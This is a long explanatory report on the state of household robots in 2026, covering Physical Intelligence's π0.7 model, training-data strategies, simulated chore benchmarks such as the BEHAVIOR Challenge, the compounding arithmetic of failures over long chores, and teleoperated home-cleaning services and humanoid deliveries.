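With π0.7, released in April 2026, Physical Intelligence went back to a single model for all tasks. The company trained it on failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and film of people doing chores, as well as on good recordings. Because ordinary imitation would copy the clumsiness, Ai and colleagues label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. In use, the software gives the model the labels for high speed, a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

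The company tested whether the labels matter by training eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the data or all of it, each with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as lower-quality data was added, while those without could get worse. This matters commercially because mediocre recordings are much easier to get than excellent ones. The training data also included practice runs by the specialised π∗0.6 models, and π0.7 matched those models at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes without separate training for each task.

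The new model also followed instructions better. In four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, it received sequences of three to six instructions and carried out more of them correctly than π0.5 or π0.6. In another test, the instructions were the opposite of what the recordings showed, such as putting the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish bin. Earlier models tended to do what the recordings showed anyway. A household robot must be able to depart from its training data when instructed, because households do things differently. Some people, for example, keep their saucepans in the oven.

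In the most surprising result, π0.7 folded a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. The company had recorded shirt folding on small, light arms. The larger robot succeeded in 80% of trials, with the help of generated pictures of each next step. It gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, whereas the small robot's operators had usually tilted the gripper.

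Ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same job by remote control, also for the first time on that robot, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. That figure doesn't match the 30 trials that Ai and colleagues report, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%. Thirty trials also leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, too wide to show that the robot and the operators were equally good. Folding by remote control is also harder than folding by hand, and the shirt started flat on a table, whereas laundry usually arrives in a heap. Even so, the result suggests that companies can collect data on cheap robots and use it to train different ones, and that a new robot design would not make the old recordings useless.

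In one test, a robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. An early version succeeded 5% of the time. Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, and her colleagues spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task, and the success rate rose to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The robot could evidently already make the necessary movements, but it needed better instructions to make them reliably. Few buyers would want to spend half an hour rewording a request to a robot, but a company could do it once for each popular appliance.

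π0.7 managed only part of the job when given a single command to load the air fryer, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes how the company then used these spoken instructions to train the network that breaks a job into steps, after which the robot could do the task without a coach. This required no new recordings of a person steering the robot's arms, though someone still had to teach it the task. Sergey Levine, one of the company's founders, told a reporter that you can't yet just ask the robot to make toast.

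The novelty of the task is disputed. After a long search, the company found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some material in DROID, a public collection of robot data. It described all of this as quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Those steps make up most of the test task, which used a sweet potato instead of a bottle.

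Ai and colleagues concede that they often can't tell which tasks are truly new to the model, and argue that generalisation means recombining familiar pieces. That is a reasonable answer for someone who just wants a sweet potato cooked, but it is less satisfactory for predicting what the robot will do next. If success depends on a similar recording somewhere in the data, nobody can know in advance whether the robot will manage a pressure cooker. Overall, π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at tasks in its training data, and in 60% to 80% when the task, or its combination with a particular robot, is new.

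The table shows which of the main results come from unfamiliar homes.

| Model | Test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Putting away dishes, clearing bedroom floors | Homes absent from the training data | 83% of subtasks |
| π∗0.6 | Folding T-shirts and shorts, making espresso | Prepared workstation | Over 90% |
| π∗0.6 | Folding unfamiliar laundry for two hours | New home | One uninterrupted run |
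| π0.7 | Following three to six instructions in a row | Four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data | Better than π0.5 and π0.6 |
| π0.7 | Folding a shirt on a robot with no folding data | Shirt laid flat on a table | 80% |

The highest success rates come from prepared settings. Physical Intelligence also ran all these tests itself and mostly compared its models with its own earlier ones.

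### Gloves, film and other sources of data

Teleoperation produces exactly the data a robot needs, but it occupies both a robot and an operator the whole time. Other companies differ from Physical Intelligence mainly in how far they try to avoid this.

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, also began with teleoperation. It trained its Helix model, released in February 2025, on about 500 hours of recordings. Helix has two networks, the larger of which has 7 billion parameters and interprets the scene seven to nine times a second. The smaller has 80 million and updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. This lets the robot react quickly without running the larger network for each correction. In September 2025 Figure announced that it would also collect video of people doing their housework in apartments owned by the property company Brookfield.

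Google DeepMind has put more emphasis on planning. In its Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from September 2025, one model splits a request into steps and can look up information online, such as local rules for sorting rubbish. A vision-language-action model then carries out the steps. Google trained this second model on several robots with different bodies so that skills recorded on one would transfer to the others, much as shirt folding did with π0.7.

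Sunday Robotics, a Californian start-up, records its training data without a robot. People wear a glove shaped like the hand of its wheeled robot, Memo, while they clear their own tables. They work at close to normal speed, and the robot can copy each recorded grip because its hand matches the glove. The company said in November 2025 that it had about 10 million recordings from more than 500 homes. That is far more variety than the hundred or so homes used to train π0.5, but the glove records only what the hand does, so the software has to work out how the rest of the robot should move to put its hand in the same place.

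1X, which makes the humanoid NEO, relies more heavily on video. In January 2026 it presented a model that generates a short video of NEO doing the requested task. A second network then works out the joint movements that would produce the motion shown. The video generator can learn from the almost unlimited supply of ordinary web video and needs comparatively little footage of the robot. Ai and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach. They found that π0.7 trained much faster when given an image of the near future, because it then only had to find the movement that connects two images. However, a generated video can show physics incorrectly, and it doesn't show how hard a hand is squeezing a glass.

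Dyna Robotics (2026), another Californian company, has taken the use of human video furthest. It announced in August 2026 that it had trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of video shot from people's own point of view. That is about 2,500 times as long as the recordings from wheeled robots used to train π0.5. The comparison overstates the video's value, since the video contains no robot movements. But Dyna reports that the model improved predictably as the amount of video grew, and Physical Intelligence had found in December 2025 that models benefit more from human video once they have trained on a wider variety of scenes, tasks and robots. Human video may therefore reduce the need for robot recordings without replacing them.

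These companies have not tested their robots on the same chores in the same homes, so nobody can say which kind of data works best. Their approaches are also becoming more alike: Figure has added film of people to its teleoperation data, and π0.7 trains on film, web data and recordings from many robots.

### Larger models and practice on many tasks

Models continued to grow during 2026. In October a start-up released one with 50 billion parameters, as Koetsier reported in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (2026). That is ten times the size of π0.7. A larger network may recognise more objects and follow more complicated instructions, but it needs more computation for every movement, which is a problem when a robot must react quickly, for example to catch a slipping plate.

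In the same month, Physical Intelligence let other companies start training its newest models for their own robots. Customers upload recordings, and the company uses them to adapt a model, which it runs on its own computers, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). The service makes robots easier to develop, but it also shows that a general model usually still needs extra training before it is good enough for a particular job. The company had not named a newer model by early December 2026, so π0.7 was still the latest in the series.

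Extra training for each job would be a serious obstacle in homes, where there are dozens of jobs and each comes up only occasionally. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tried to avoid this by having a model practise many tasks at once in simulation, then tested it on tasks it had not practised. The simplest method, copying the successful attempts, helped only a little with the new tasks. Training a second network to score possible movements, then adjusting the model towards high-scoring ones, worked much better.

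Performance on unpractised tasks rose with the number of practised tasks, provided that those tasks called for different solutions. Opening 50 similar drawers would presumably teach a robot less than opening a drawer, a jar and a curtain. If this also works on real robots, a company could pool the practice of all the robots it has sold, and each household would benefit from the chores that robots did in other homes.

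## From single chores to running a household: where robots fail

The highest success rates in Physical Intelligence's tests, above 90%, are for single jobs such as folding a T-shirt. Cleaning up after dinner takes dozens of such jobs in a row, and one failure can spoil the result.

### The arithmetic of long chores

If a chore has n steps and a robot succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole chore with probability

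pⁿ

A robot with a 95% success rate per step completes all 20 steps of a task 36% of the time. To complete 100 steps 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The precision a robot needs depends on what counts as a step. In *Foresight* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, successful runs at four simulated household tasks took an average of 427 batches of movements. If a single bad batch ruined a run, the robot could get only about one batch in 4,000 wrong and still succeed 90% of the time. Most chores allow more mistakes than that. For example, a slightly crooked grip will usually still hold a cup.

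A robot can also try again. Suppose it detects a failed step with probability d and then gets one more attempt with the same chance of success. The step now succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p)·d·p

A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time. If it detects 80% of its failures and retries those steps once, with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 98.8% and it completes all 20 steps 79% of the time. If it detected every failure, it would complete them 95% of the time.

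Retries tend to help less than this formula suggests. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes software that checks a robot's work in simulated kitchens and sends it recovery instructions. The software raised the success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model at single skills from 41.1% to 56.7%. One independent retry after every failure would have raised it to 65%.

A robot that repeats the same movement in the same situation is likely to fail in the same way. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, tests this on a real robot making pour-over coffee. After the robot failed at either of two steps with the coffee filter, repeating the attempt worked in 14 of 100 trials for one step and 8 of 100 for the other. When an extra network adjusted the next attempt using the record of the failed one, the robot succeeded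 in 94 and 82 of 100 trials.

Failures probably also cluster by household. Suppose a robot never fails in half of all homes and fails at 10% of steps in the other half, perhaps because the lighting there is poor. Its average success rate is 95% per step, and it completes 20-step chores 56% of the time, compared with 36% if failures were spread evenly across homes. But owners in the second half would see it succeed only 12% of the time, and buyers can't tell from an average success rate which half they will be in.

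Some errors also can't be fixed by trying again. If a robot drops an egg, the egg breaks and the floor needs cleaning.

### The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition run by a Stanford University laboratory, tests whether robots can do long chores in simulated houses. The 2025 challenge had 50 tasks, such as putting dishes away, hanging pictures and cooking bacon. The simulated robot had wheels, a bending torso and two arms with pincer grippers. Teams could train their systems on 10,000 demonstrations, 200 for each task, which people had recorded by steering the robot. The demonstrations lasted 6.6 minutes on average.

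The main score gives partial credit based on the share of a task's goals that the robot achieved, much as Physical Intelligence's cleaning tests did. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the winner scored 0.26 on hidden tests and fully completed 12.4% of its runs. Five of the 18 entries listed never completed a task.

The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, studied its failures and found that the length of a task mattered less than whether it contained a difficult step. The tasks its robot never completed usually had one step that either needed great precision or had to come at exactly the right point in a sequence. The human operators often failed at some of these steps too.

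The training data contained only successes, so when the robot missed an object and closed its gripper on nothing, it often didn't try again. The team added a rule that opened the gripper whenever it had closed completely, since that probably meant it had missed. The robot then began to recover from missed grasps.

Some failures came from poor vision. *Openpi Comet* (2025), by the runner-up team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that sharper camera images raised the robot's success rate at turning on a radio from 30% to 60%.

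### A fourfold improvement in a year

The 2026 competition, which closed in October, had 100 tasks in seven houses and 20,000 demonstrations, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge website. It also cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the human operators' average. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed entry, IF1001, and gives the official results.

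| Year | Place | Team | Partial-credit score | Runs fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025 | 2 | Comet | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2025 | 3 | SimpleAI Robot | 0.159 | 10.8% |
| 2026 | 1 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026 | 2 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026 | 3 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |

On the 50 tasks from 2025, IF1001 completed 38% of its runs on the public tests, compared with 11% for the previous year's winner, despite having less time, so easier new tasks alone do not explain the improvement.

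But IF1001 was inconsistent. He and colleagues picked the best result for each starting situation from all their past test runs, which used various versions of the software. This gave a success rate of 79.5%, about twice what one fixed system achieved. Some version could do most of the tasks at least once, but an owner needs a robot that works whenever there is a chore to do. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbids teams from assembling a submission from their best runs.

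Hidden tests also help check developers' own figures. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that its system, A²-MEAS, completed 45.4% of runs on the public tests, but the competition entry of that name completed only 32.0% on the hidden tests. The developers may have improved the system after the deadline, or it may have suited the public tests unusually well.

The table shows how IF1001 did at some of the more familiar chores, averaged over three rounds of ten runs on the public tests.

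| Simulated task | Runs fully completed | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up rubbish | 100% | 1.00 |
| Putting dishes away after cleaning | 87% | 0.94 |
| Washing a baseball cap | 73% | 0.73 |
| Tidying a bedroom | 57% | 0.78 |
| Setting the table | 23% | 0.67 |
| Tidying a living room | 20% | 0.62 |
| Vacuuming floors | 10% | 0.10 |
| Picking up toys | 0% | 0.45 |

The robot often set most of the table but seldom all of it, as one would expect if small failures add up over many steps. It was also very bad at vacuuming, a task that cheap robot vacuums do every day.

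Robot Learning Collective returned in 2026 with more members and came ninth. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's failures on ten tasks in the two years. Full completions rose from 20% to 36%. Failures from doing things in the wrong order dropped by about half, and the robot fell over less often. But clumsiness accounted for about 30 failures in both years. Larchenko and colleagues suggest that the robot was now reaching difficult steps that it would previously have failed too early to attempt.

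Their robot's score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero. In all the demonstrations, the tray of bacon was at the same height in the fridge, but in seven of the ten tests it was on a shelf 41 centimetres lower. The shelf can't be the whole explanation, because the robot also scored zero in the other three tests. Still, any family could cause the same problem by putting the bacon somewhere else.

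### Kitchens it has not practised in

RoboCasa365 is a set of 365 simulated kitchen tasks, with 2,500 kitchens for training. Researchers test robots on 50 of the tasks, divided into single skills, sequences that appear in the training data and sequences that don't. When Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark in *RoboCasa365*, their best model succeeded at 43.0% of single skills, 9.6% of familiar sequences and 4.4% of new ones. By 3 October 2026, the top entry on the official leaderboard had reached 79.3%, 55.8% and 36.7%, according to *Axiom-0* (2026).

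These results fit the arithmetic of long chores fairly well. A model that succeeds at 43% of single skills would complete 9.6% of sequences if each required about 2.8 such skills. The same calculation gives 2.5 skills for the October leader, and about four for both models on new sequences. Nasiriany and colleagues designed the new sequences to be about as hard as the familiar ones, so doing familiar things in a new order seems to lower the robot's success rate about as much as adding one or two steps.

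*EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports much higher scores, 71.3% for new sequences and 77.0% overall, for a system that keeps learning from its own attempts. Such results are hard to compare because, according to *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), the official board tests robots in the kitchens used for training, while some other groups use different kitchens.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that another model scrubbed a chopping board in 90% of attempts and loaded a dishwasher in 54%, but packed identical lunches in only 6%. It turned on an electric kettle in 90% of attempts but turned off a stove in only 46%, a rate that would be alarming in a real kitchen.

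### What simulation leaves out

Simulation lets researchers run far more tests than they could in real homes. Larchenko and colleagues ran 1,000 long chores in about 20 hours for roughly $300. Every team also faces the same tasks, whereas companies that test real robots usually choose their own.

But a score of 48% in the BEHAVIOR Challenge doesn't mean that a robot could do half the chores in an ordinary house. Object positions vary between tests, but each of the 100 tasks comes with 200 demonstrations, the goal is unambiguous, and nobody interrupts the robot. On the other hand, a simulated robot fails when time runs out, even though a real one could often carry on for another ten minutes.

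Tests with real robots avoid some of these problems but tend to be small. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, say that researchers usually make fewer than 15 attempts per task. Even if a robot succeeded 15 times out of 15, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 82%, which would give it a 2% chance of completing 20 steps in a row. Showing that a robot succeeds 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Liao and colleagues made 2,331 attempts at just three tasks, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's view. They note that robots usually cope better with changes in lighting or background than with changes in the position of the camera or objects.

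Independent tests in lived-in homes are rare. In 2024, researchers at New York University took a robot called OK-Robot to ten homes and asked it to pick up named objects and drop them somewhere else. It succeeded 58.5% of the time, or about 82% after they had removed the clutter. The test used an older system and covered only a single step, but many people would want a robot because their homes are cluttered. Physical Intelligence later tested π0.5 on longer chores in unfamiliar homes, but the company ran those tests itself.

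### A load of laundry

Folding, which gets most of the attention in robot laundry, comes late in the process. The table shows where a general household robot is most likely to fail at each stage.

| Stage | Weak link |
|---|---|
| Collecting clothes | Finding a sock under the bed, and telling worn clothes from clean ones on a chair |
| Emptying pockets | Detecting a coin or tissue through cloth |
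| Sorting | Finding the care label, and recognising wool that will shrink |
| Loading and starting the washer | Getting every sleeve inside the door, and measuring detergent |
| Moving wet clothes to the dryer | Untangling heavy cloth, and spotting a sock stuck to the drum |
| Folding | Buttoned shirts, and clothes that are inside out |
| Putting clothes away | Knowing whose they are, and fitting them into a full drawer |

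A person can check pockets by patting them, but a robot's camera can't see into them and most grippers can't feel what is inside. Industrial laundries use X-ray scanners, which few families would want at home. A robot could instead turn every pocket inside out, but this would add several fiddly steps for each pair of trousers.

Suppose a load of laundry has 30 items and the robot handles each one five times, to pick it up, load it, unload it, fold it and put it away. If each of those 150 handlings has a 99% chance of success, the robot has a 22% chance of a perfect load and makes 1.5 mistakes on average. Most owners would accept a sock or two on the floor. They would be less forgiving of a pen in the wash or a woollen jumper in the dryer, and a robot may not detect the mistake until the load comes out.

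Putting clothes away depends on knowledge that no general training data contains. A network can recognise a black T-shirt, but it can't identify from the picture which of two teenagers owns it. The family would have to teach the robot, correct its mistakes and update it when one child outgrows the shirt.

### Hands and speed

A person looking for keys in a bag relies almost entirely on touch. Most of the robots in these tests use pincers and cameras, so they must infer from images whether a grip is secure. Larchenko and colleagues also let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control their simulated robot without contact or force data. The model struggled with pouring and sometimes knocked things over.

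Yet Astra did far better than the team's own model on 14 of the hardest tasks, with an average score of 0.639 against 0.108. It practised each task beforehand, and during the tests it examined the scene, made one movement at a time and checked the result. This made it about 17 times slower than real time. The simulation paused while Astra worked out what to do, but in a real kitchen a pan of milk could boil over in that time.

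Robots that don't stop to reason can be quite fast. A study by He and colleagues looked at 60 tasks their robot could complete. The robot took an average of 211 seconds per task, while the people who had recorded the demonstrations took 313. But those people were steering a simulated robot, which is slower than working by hand. The software also ignored limits on how hard the motors could push, so a real robot might not match that speed.

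Slowness matters less at home than in a restaurant. If a robot takes three hours to tidy the kitchen overnight, the family still has a clean kitchen at breakfast. But this works only if the robot is reliable enough to be left alone.

### Breakages, children and pets

A robot that handles 40 dishes a day and drops one in a thousand will drop about 15 a year. Few families break that many, yet 99.9% would be an excellent success rate by the standards of the tests so far. The BEHAVIOR score doesn't deduct for collateral damage, so a robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the sink can still get full marks if the vase isn't part of the task.

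Injuries are a more serious risk. A 60-kilogram humanoid walking at one metre a second has about 30 joules of kinetic energy. If it falls and its centre of gravity drops by 80 centimetres, it releases about 470 joules, nearly 16 times as much. A factory arm can usually be made safe by cutting its power, but a two-legged robot without power collapses. A wide, wheeled base reduces this danger but can't climb stairs. Light limbs and soft covers also help, but they make the robot somewhat weaker.

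Children and pets also behave in ways that are hard to plan for. A toddler may hang on to the robot's arm, and a cat may be asleep in the washing machine. A robot that stopped whenever something moved unexpectedly would be safer, but in a busy home it might never finish the washing-up. A household robot would also need to recognise dangers that arise after it has finished a task, such as a knife left near the edge of a table.

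### Knowing what the household wants

In a simulated task, a formal list of conditions defines success, but families rarely agree on such a list. A pile of paper on the floor might be rubbish, homework or a child's art project, and a robot told to "tidy the living room" can't tell which from the instruction alone. It could ask, but if there were 60 things on the floor and it were unsure about 5% of them, it would ask three questions every time it tidied.

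Language models make this problem easier, since they can store instructions and predict what people usually want. But some wrong predictions do more harm than others. Putting a mug in the wrong cupboard is mildly annoying, while throwing away a letter may be impossible to undo, so a robot would need to estimate how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. A new human cleaner also has to guess what people want, but usually knows without asking not to throw away a passport.

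### Moravec's paradox and the Robot Olympics

*AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers could do well at mathematics and chess but lacked "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". The usual explanation for this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is that evolution refined movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how complicated they are, while arithmetic is recent and people find it hard.

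The paradox also applies within robotics. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that a robot able to do a backflip may struggle to pick up a glass of water. A backflip needs strength and balance but doesn't require handling unfamiliar objects.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson turned this idea into a set of 15 challenges, with bronze, silver and gold levels in each of five categories. They included opening a door with a key, spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out. Holson expected them to take years, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

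Physical Intelligence says in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that it gave its existing model extra training for each challenge, usually with less than nine hours of new data. The robot won gold in three categories and silver in two. It couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool the rules didn't allow. A comparison model without the company's earlier robot training completed none of the challenges.

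Holson had chosen some tasks because he thought they needed force sensors or hands with many fingers, but the robot did them with cameras and pincers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, as quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

This result refutes the strongest version of the paradox, that everyday handiwork is beyond current machines. It doesn't refute a weaker version, that machines can't yet do such work reliably, because the robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average. At that rate, a robot would manage two such tasks in a row 27% of the time. The company had not tried to maximise reliability, and its work on laundry and espresso shows that practice can help a great deal. Holson has since set harder challenges. One, described in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, is to take a rubbish bag out through a door, down some steps and through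 a gate, and then pull the bin to the kerb.

### Will more data make robots reliable?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots have far too little data to repeat the success of language models. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. The million hours of video used to train Dyna's DYNA-2 model come to 114 years. Goldberg therefore wants engineers to combine learning with older methods based on geometry and physics. Robots built this way could do useful work sooner and collect data as they worked.

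The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how much data a household robot needs, and an hour of video contains different information from an hour of reading. The gap could close quickly once robots sell well. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in a decade. But people must first want to buy robots that aren't yet reliable.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba, objects to the kind of data used to train robots as well as the amount. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that humanoids won't learn dexterity by watching people, because video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and engineers have no established way to record touch as they do sound and images. Brooks also advised people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*,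 is similarly sceptical of relying on large-scale data, and says robots still can't match a toddler's dexterity.

The Robot Olympics are some evidence against Brooks's view, since the robot spread peanut butter without a sense of touch. But getting from 52% to 99% could still require touch. Larchenko and colleagues found persistent clumsiness, which is consistent with this, although their robot's low-resolution images and rigid pincers could also explain it.

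Developers reply that a lack of data explains the paradox. People don't write down how to scrub a greasy pan because everyone already knows, so a model trained on the web can't learn it there. Physical Intelligence argues that once a model has learned a wide range of physical skills, each new one needs much less data. The comparison model failed all of Holson's challenges, which supports this. A test in *Openpi Comet* also supports it. A model trained on one task at a time succeeded at only two of the 50 BEHAVIOR tasks, and models trained on more tasks together succeeded at more.

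The past year's results support the developers' view that household robots are improving. Between the two BEHAVIOR competitions, the best system's failure rate fell by about two-fifths, from 88% to 52%. If it kept falling by two-fifths a year, the winner would complete about 90% of runs in 2029. Two competitions with different tasks are a weak basis for a forecast, and progress on RoboCasa365 has been faster. The last few per cent of failures may also be harder to eliminate than the first, if they depend on touch or on rare situations that hardly appear in any data. Even at 90%, a robot given ten chores a day would leave about one unfinished, and a person would have to finish it.

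## Home robots in use and the remote workers who steer them

When a household robot can't finish a chore, a person elsewhere can take over. In San Francisco, the start-up Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to clean apartments while its employees steer them from an office in the city. As of December 2026, few other companies had general household robots working for paying customers. Most had taken deposits, announced trials or set target dates.

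### Tau's cleaning service

Tau opened its service to selected applicants in late July 2026 at $30 an hour, as ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reported. The robots vacuum, wipe counters, clear clutter and empty bins. They don't handle medication or cash, and an adult must stay home for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026) that the company had only eight humanoids in August and used most of them for development.

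By early September the robots had cleaned more than 50 homes, according to Min's *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026). By early November Tau had completed a couple of hundred cleanings, or about 14 a week since the launch. A human cleaner visiting three homes a day would have done about as many. Koch said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that he wants to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027.

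A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* booked a cleaning without at first mentioning the magazine, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). On the first visit the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat for shutting down the remote operator's equipment and didn't charge for the visit. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow.

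Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026) reports that Tau now usually sends two robots to each home for one to three hours, and that the company says it also serves Los Angeles. Gatsby, a competitor in San Francisco, charges $150 a visit and says its robot works without a live operator. If that is accurate, Gatsby is well ahead of Tau. Koch says today's AI can't fully control a humanoid by itself.

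### NEO's orders and deliveries

1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that the first robots would reach homes in 2026. NEO has a soft covering and weighs 30 kilograms, so it would release about half as much energy in a fall as a 60-kilogram humanoid falling from the same height.

According to the launch announcement, NEO can open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights by itself from the first day. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert", an employee who steers the robot remotely. Such chores included vacuuming and cleaning the bathroom, according to Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026).

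Early demonstrations relied heavily on this expert mode. The Irish Times (2025) noted that the nine-minute launch video had two clips of NEO acting alone, one of it letting someone in and one of it taking a cup from someone. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter visited, an employee controlled everything the robot did, and it needed about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality* describes a demonstration in which NEO walked through the house by itself while a technician guided its hands and spoke for it. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) finds that companies already use robots commercially for getting around, but not for most household tasks.

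1X has said that orders in the first five days covered its first year's planned production of more than 10,000 robots. Customers reserve a robot with a $200 deposit, so some may change their minds. In July 2026, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) still gave the end of the year as the date for the first deliveries to American homes, and Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* also forecast deliveries in late 2026. By early December there was no clear public evidence that a paying household had received a NEO.

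### Trials and target dates

In June 2026 the Chinese company Giga World announced that it would lend humanoids to 100 ordinary households for free, starting in the third quarter. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot, SeeLight S1, makes a bed, fries tomatoes with eggs, cleans a toilet and folds laundry. More than 2,000 people wrote to the company to volunteer, including a couple aged 75 who struggled to cook and clean without help. Giga World says the robot can do long chores on its own in homes with different layouts. A trial in 100 homes would be a good test of that claim, but only if the company published how often the robot failed and how often staff had to help it.

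Another Chinese service sends a robot along with a human cleaner. The robotics company X Square and the online platform 58.com charge 149 yuan ($22) for three hours in Beijing and Shenzhen. In AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026), an X Square engineer helps the robot into an apartment, where it looks for places to tidy while a cleaner named Lin does the kitchen and windows. Lin says the robot has "reduced the workload a bit".

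American companies have mostly announced plans:

- Figure introduced its Figure 03 humanoid in October 2025 with soft coverings and other features meant for homes, but did not put it on sale to households at the time.
- Sunday Robotics said in November 2025 that it would test its wheeled robot, Memo, with 50 families in late 2026.
- Tesla has started making its first production-quality Optimus humanoids, according to Newsroom America's *Robot butler deposits, Unitree's H2-X demo and Tesla's Optimus ramp* (2026). Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in January that the public would probably be able to buy one by the end of 2027.
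- Tuesday Labs, a New York start-up, is taking $200 deposits on a $20,000 robot called Voxel, with deliveries in 2028 or later. The robot still needs a major redesign.

Roomba pioneer Rodney Brooks doubts that robots can learn dexterity from video and calls Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, 2026).

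### How many humanoids do useful work

Humanoids of any kind are still rare, and estimates vary. Barclays, a bank, estimates that companies deployed 15,000 in 2025, 90% of them in factories, warehouses and other industrial settings. That leaves about 1,500 for everything else, including homes. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotic-hand maker LinkerBot, puts the number installed that year at about 20,000. But Zhou thinks only a few thousand were working and that buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

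If 13,500 humanoids went to industrial sites and only a few thousand were working, most of those at industrial sites must have been idle or in testing. Individual companies' figures make Zhou's low count plausible. Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records, has three robots at its best-known customer's warehouse in Georgia. These robots and earlier ones have moved more than 100,000 containers there since 2024, but neither Agility nor the customer has said how many hours this took.

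A humanoid in a demonstration may also need more people than it replaces. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a robot race in which four engineers accompanied one humanoid. Two held a frame to catch it if it fell, and two steered it. At other events, operators worked out of sight behind the stage.

### A remote-controlled visit, step by step

Tau's robots arrive by minivan, and a visit begins with the customer's instructions. The operator stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and the customer can put other rooms or objects off limits.

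In Tau's office, the operator puts on virtual-reality goggles that show live video from the robot's head and both wrists. The wrist cameras show what the claws are doing. The operator can talk to the customer through a speaker, but Tau disables the microphones, so a customer who sees the robot reaching for the wrong box can't just tell the operator to stop.

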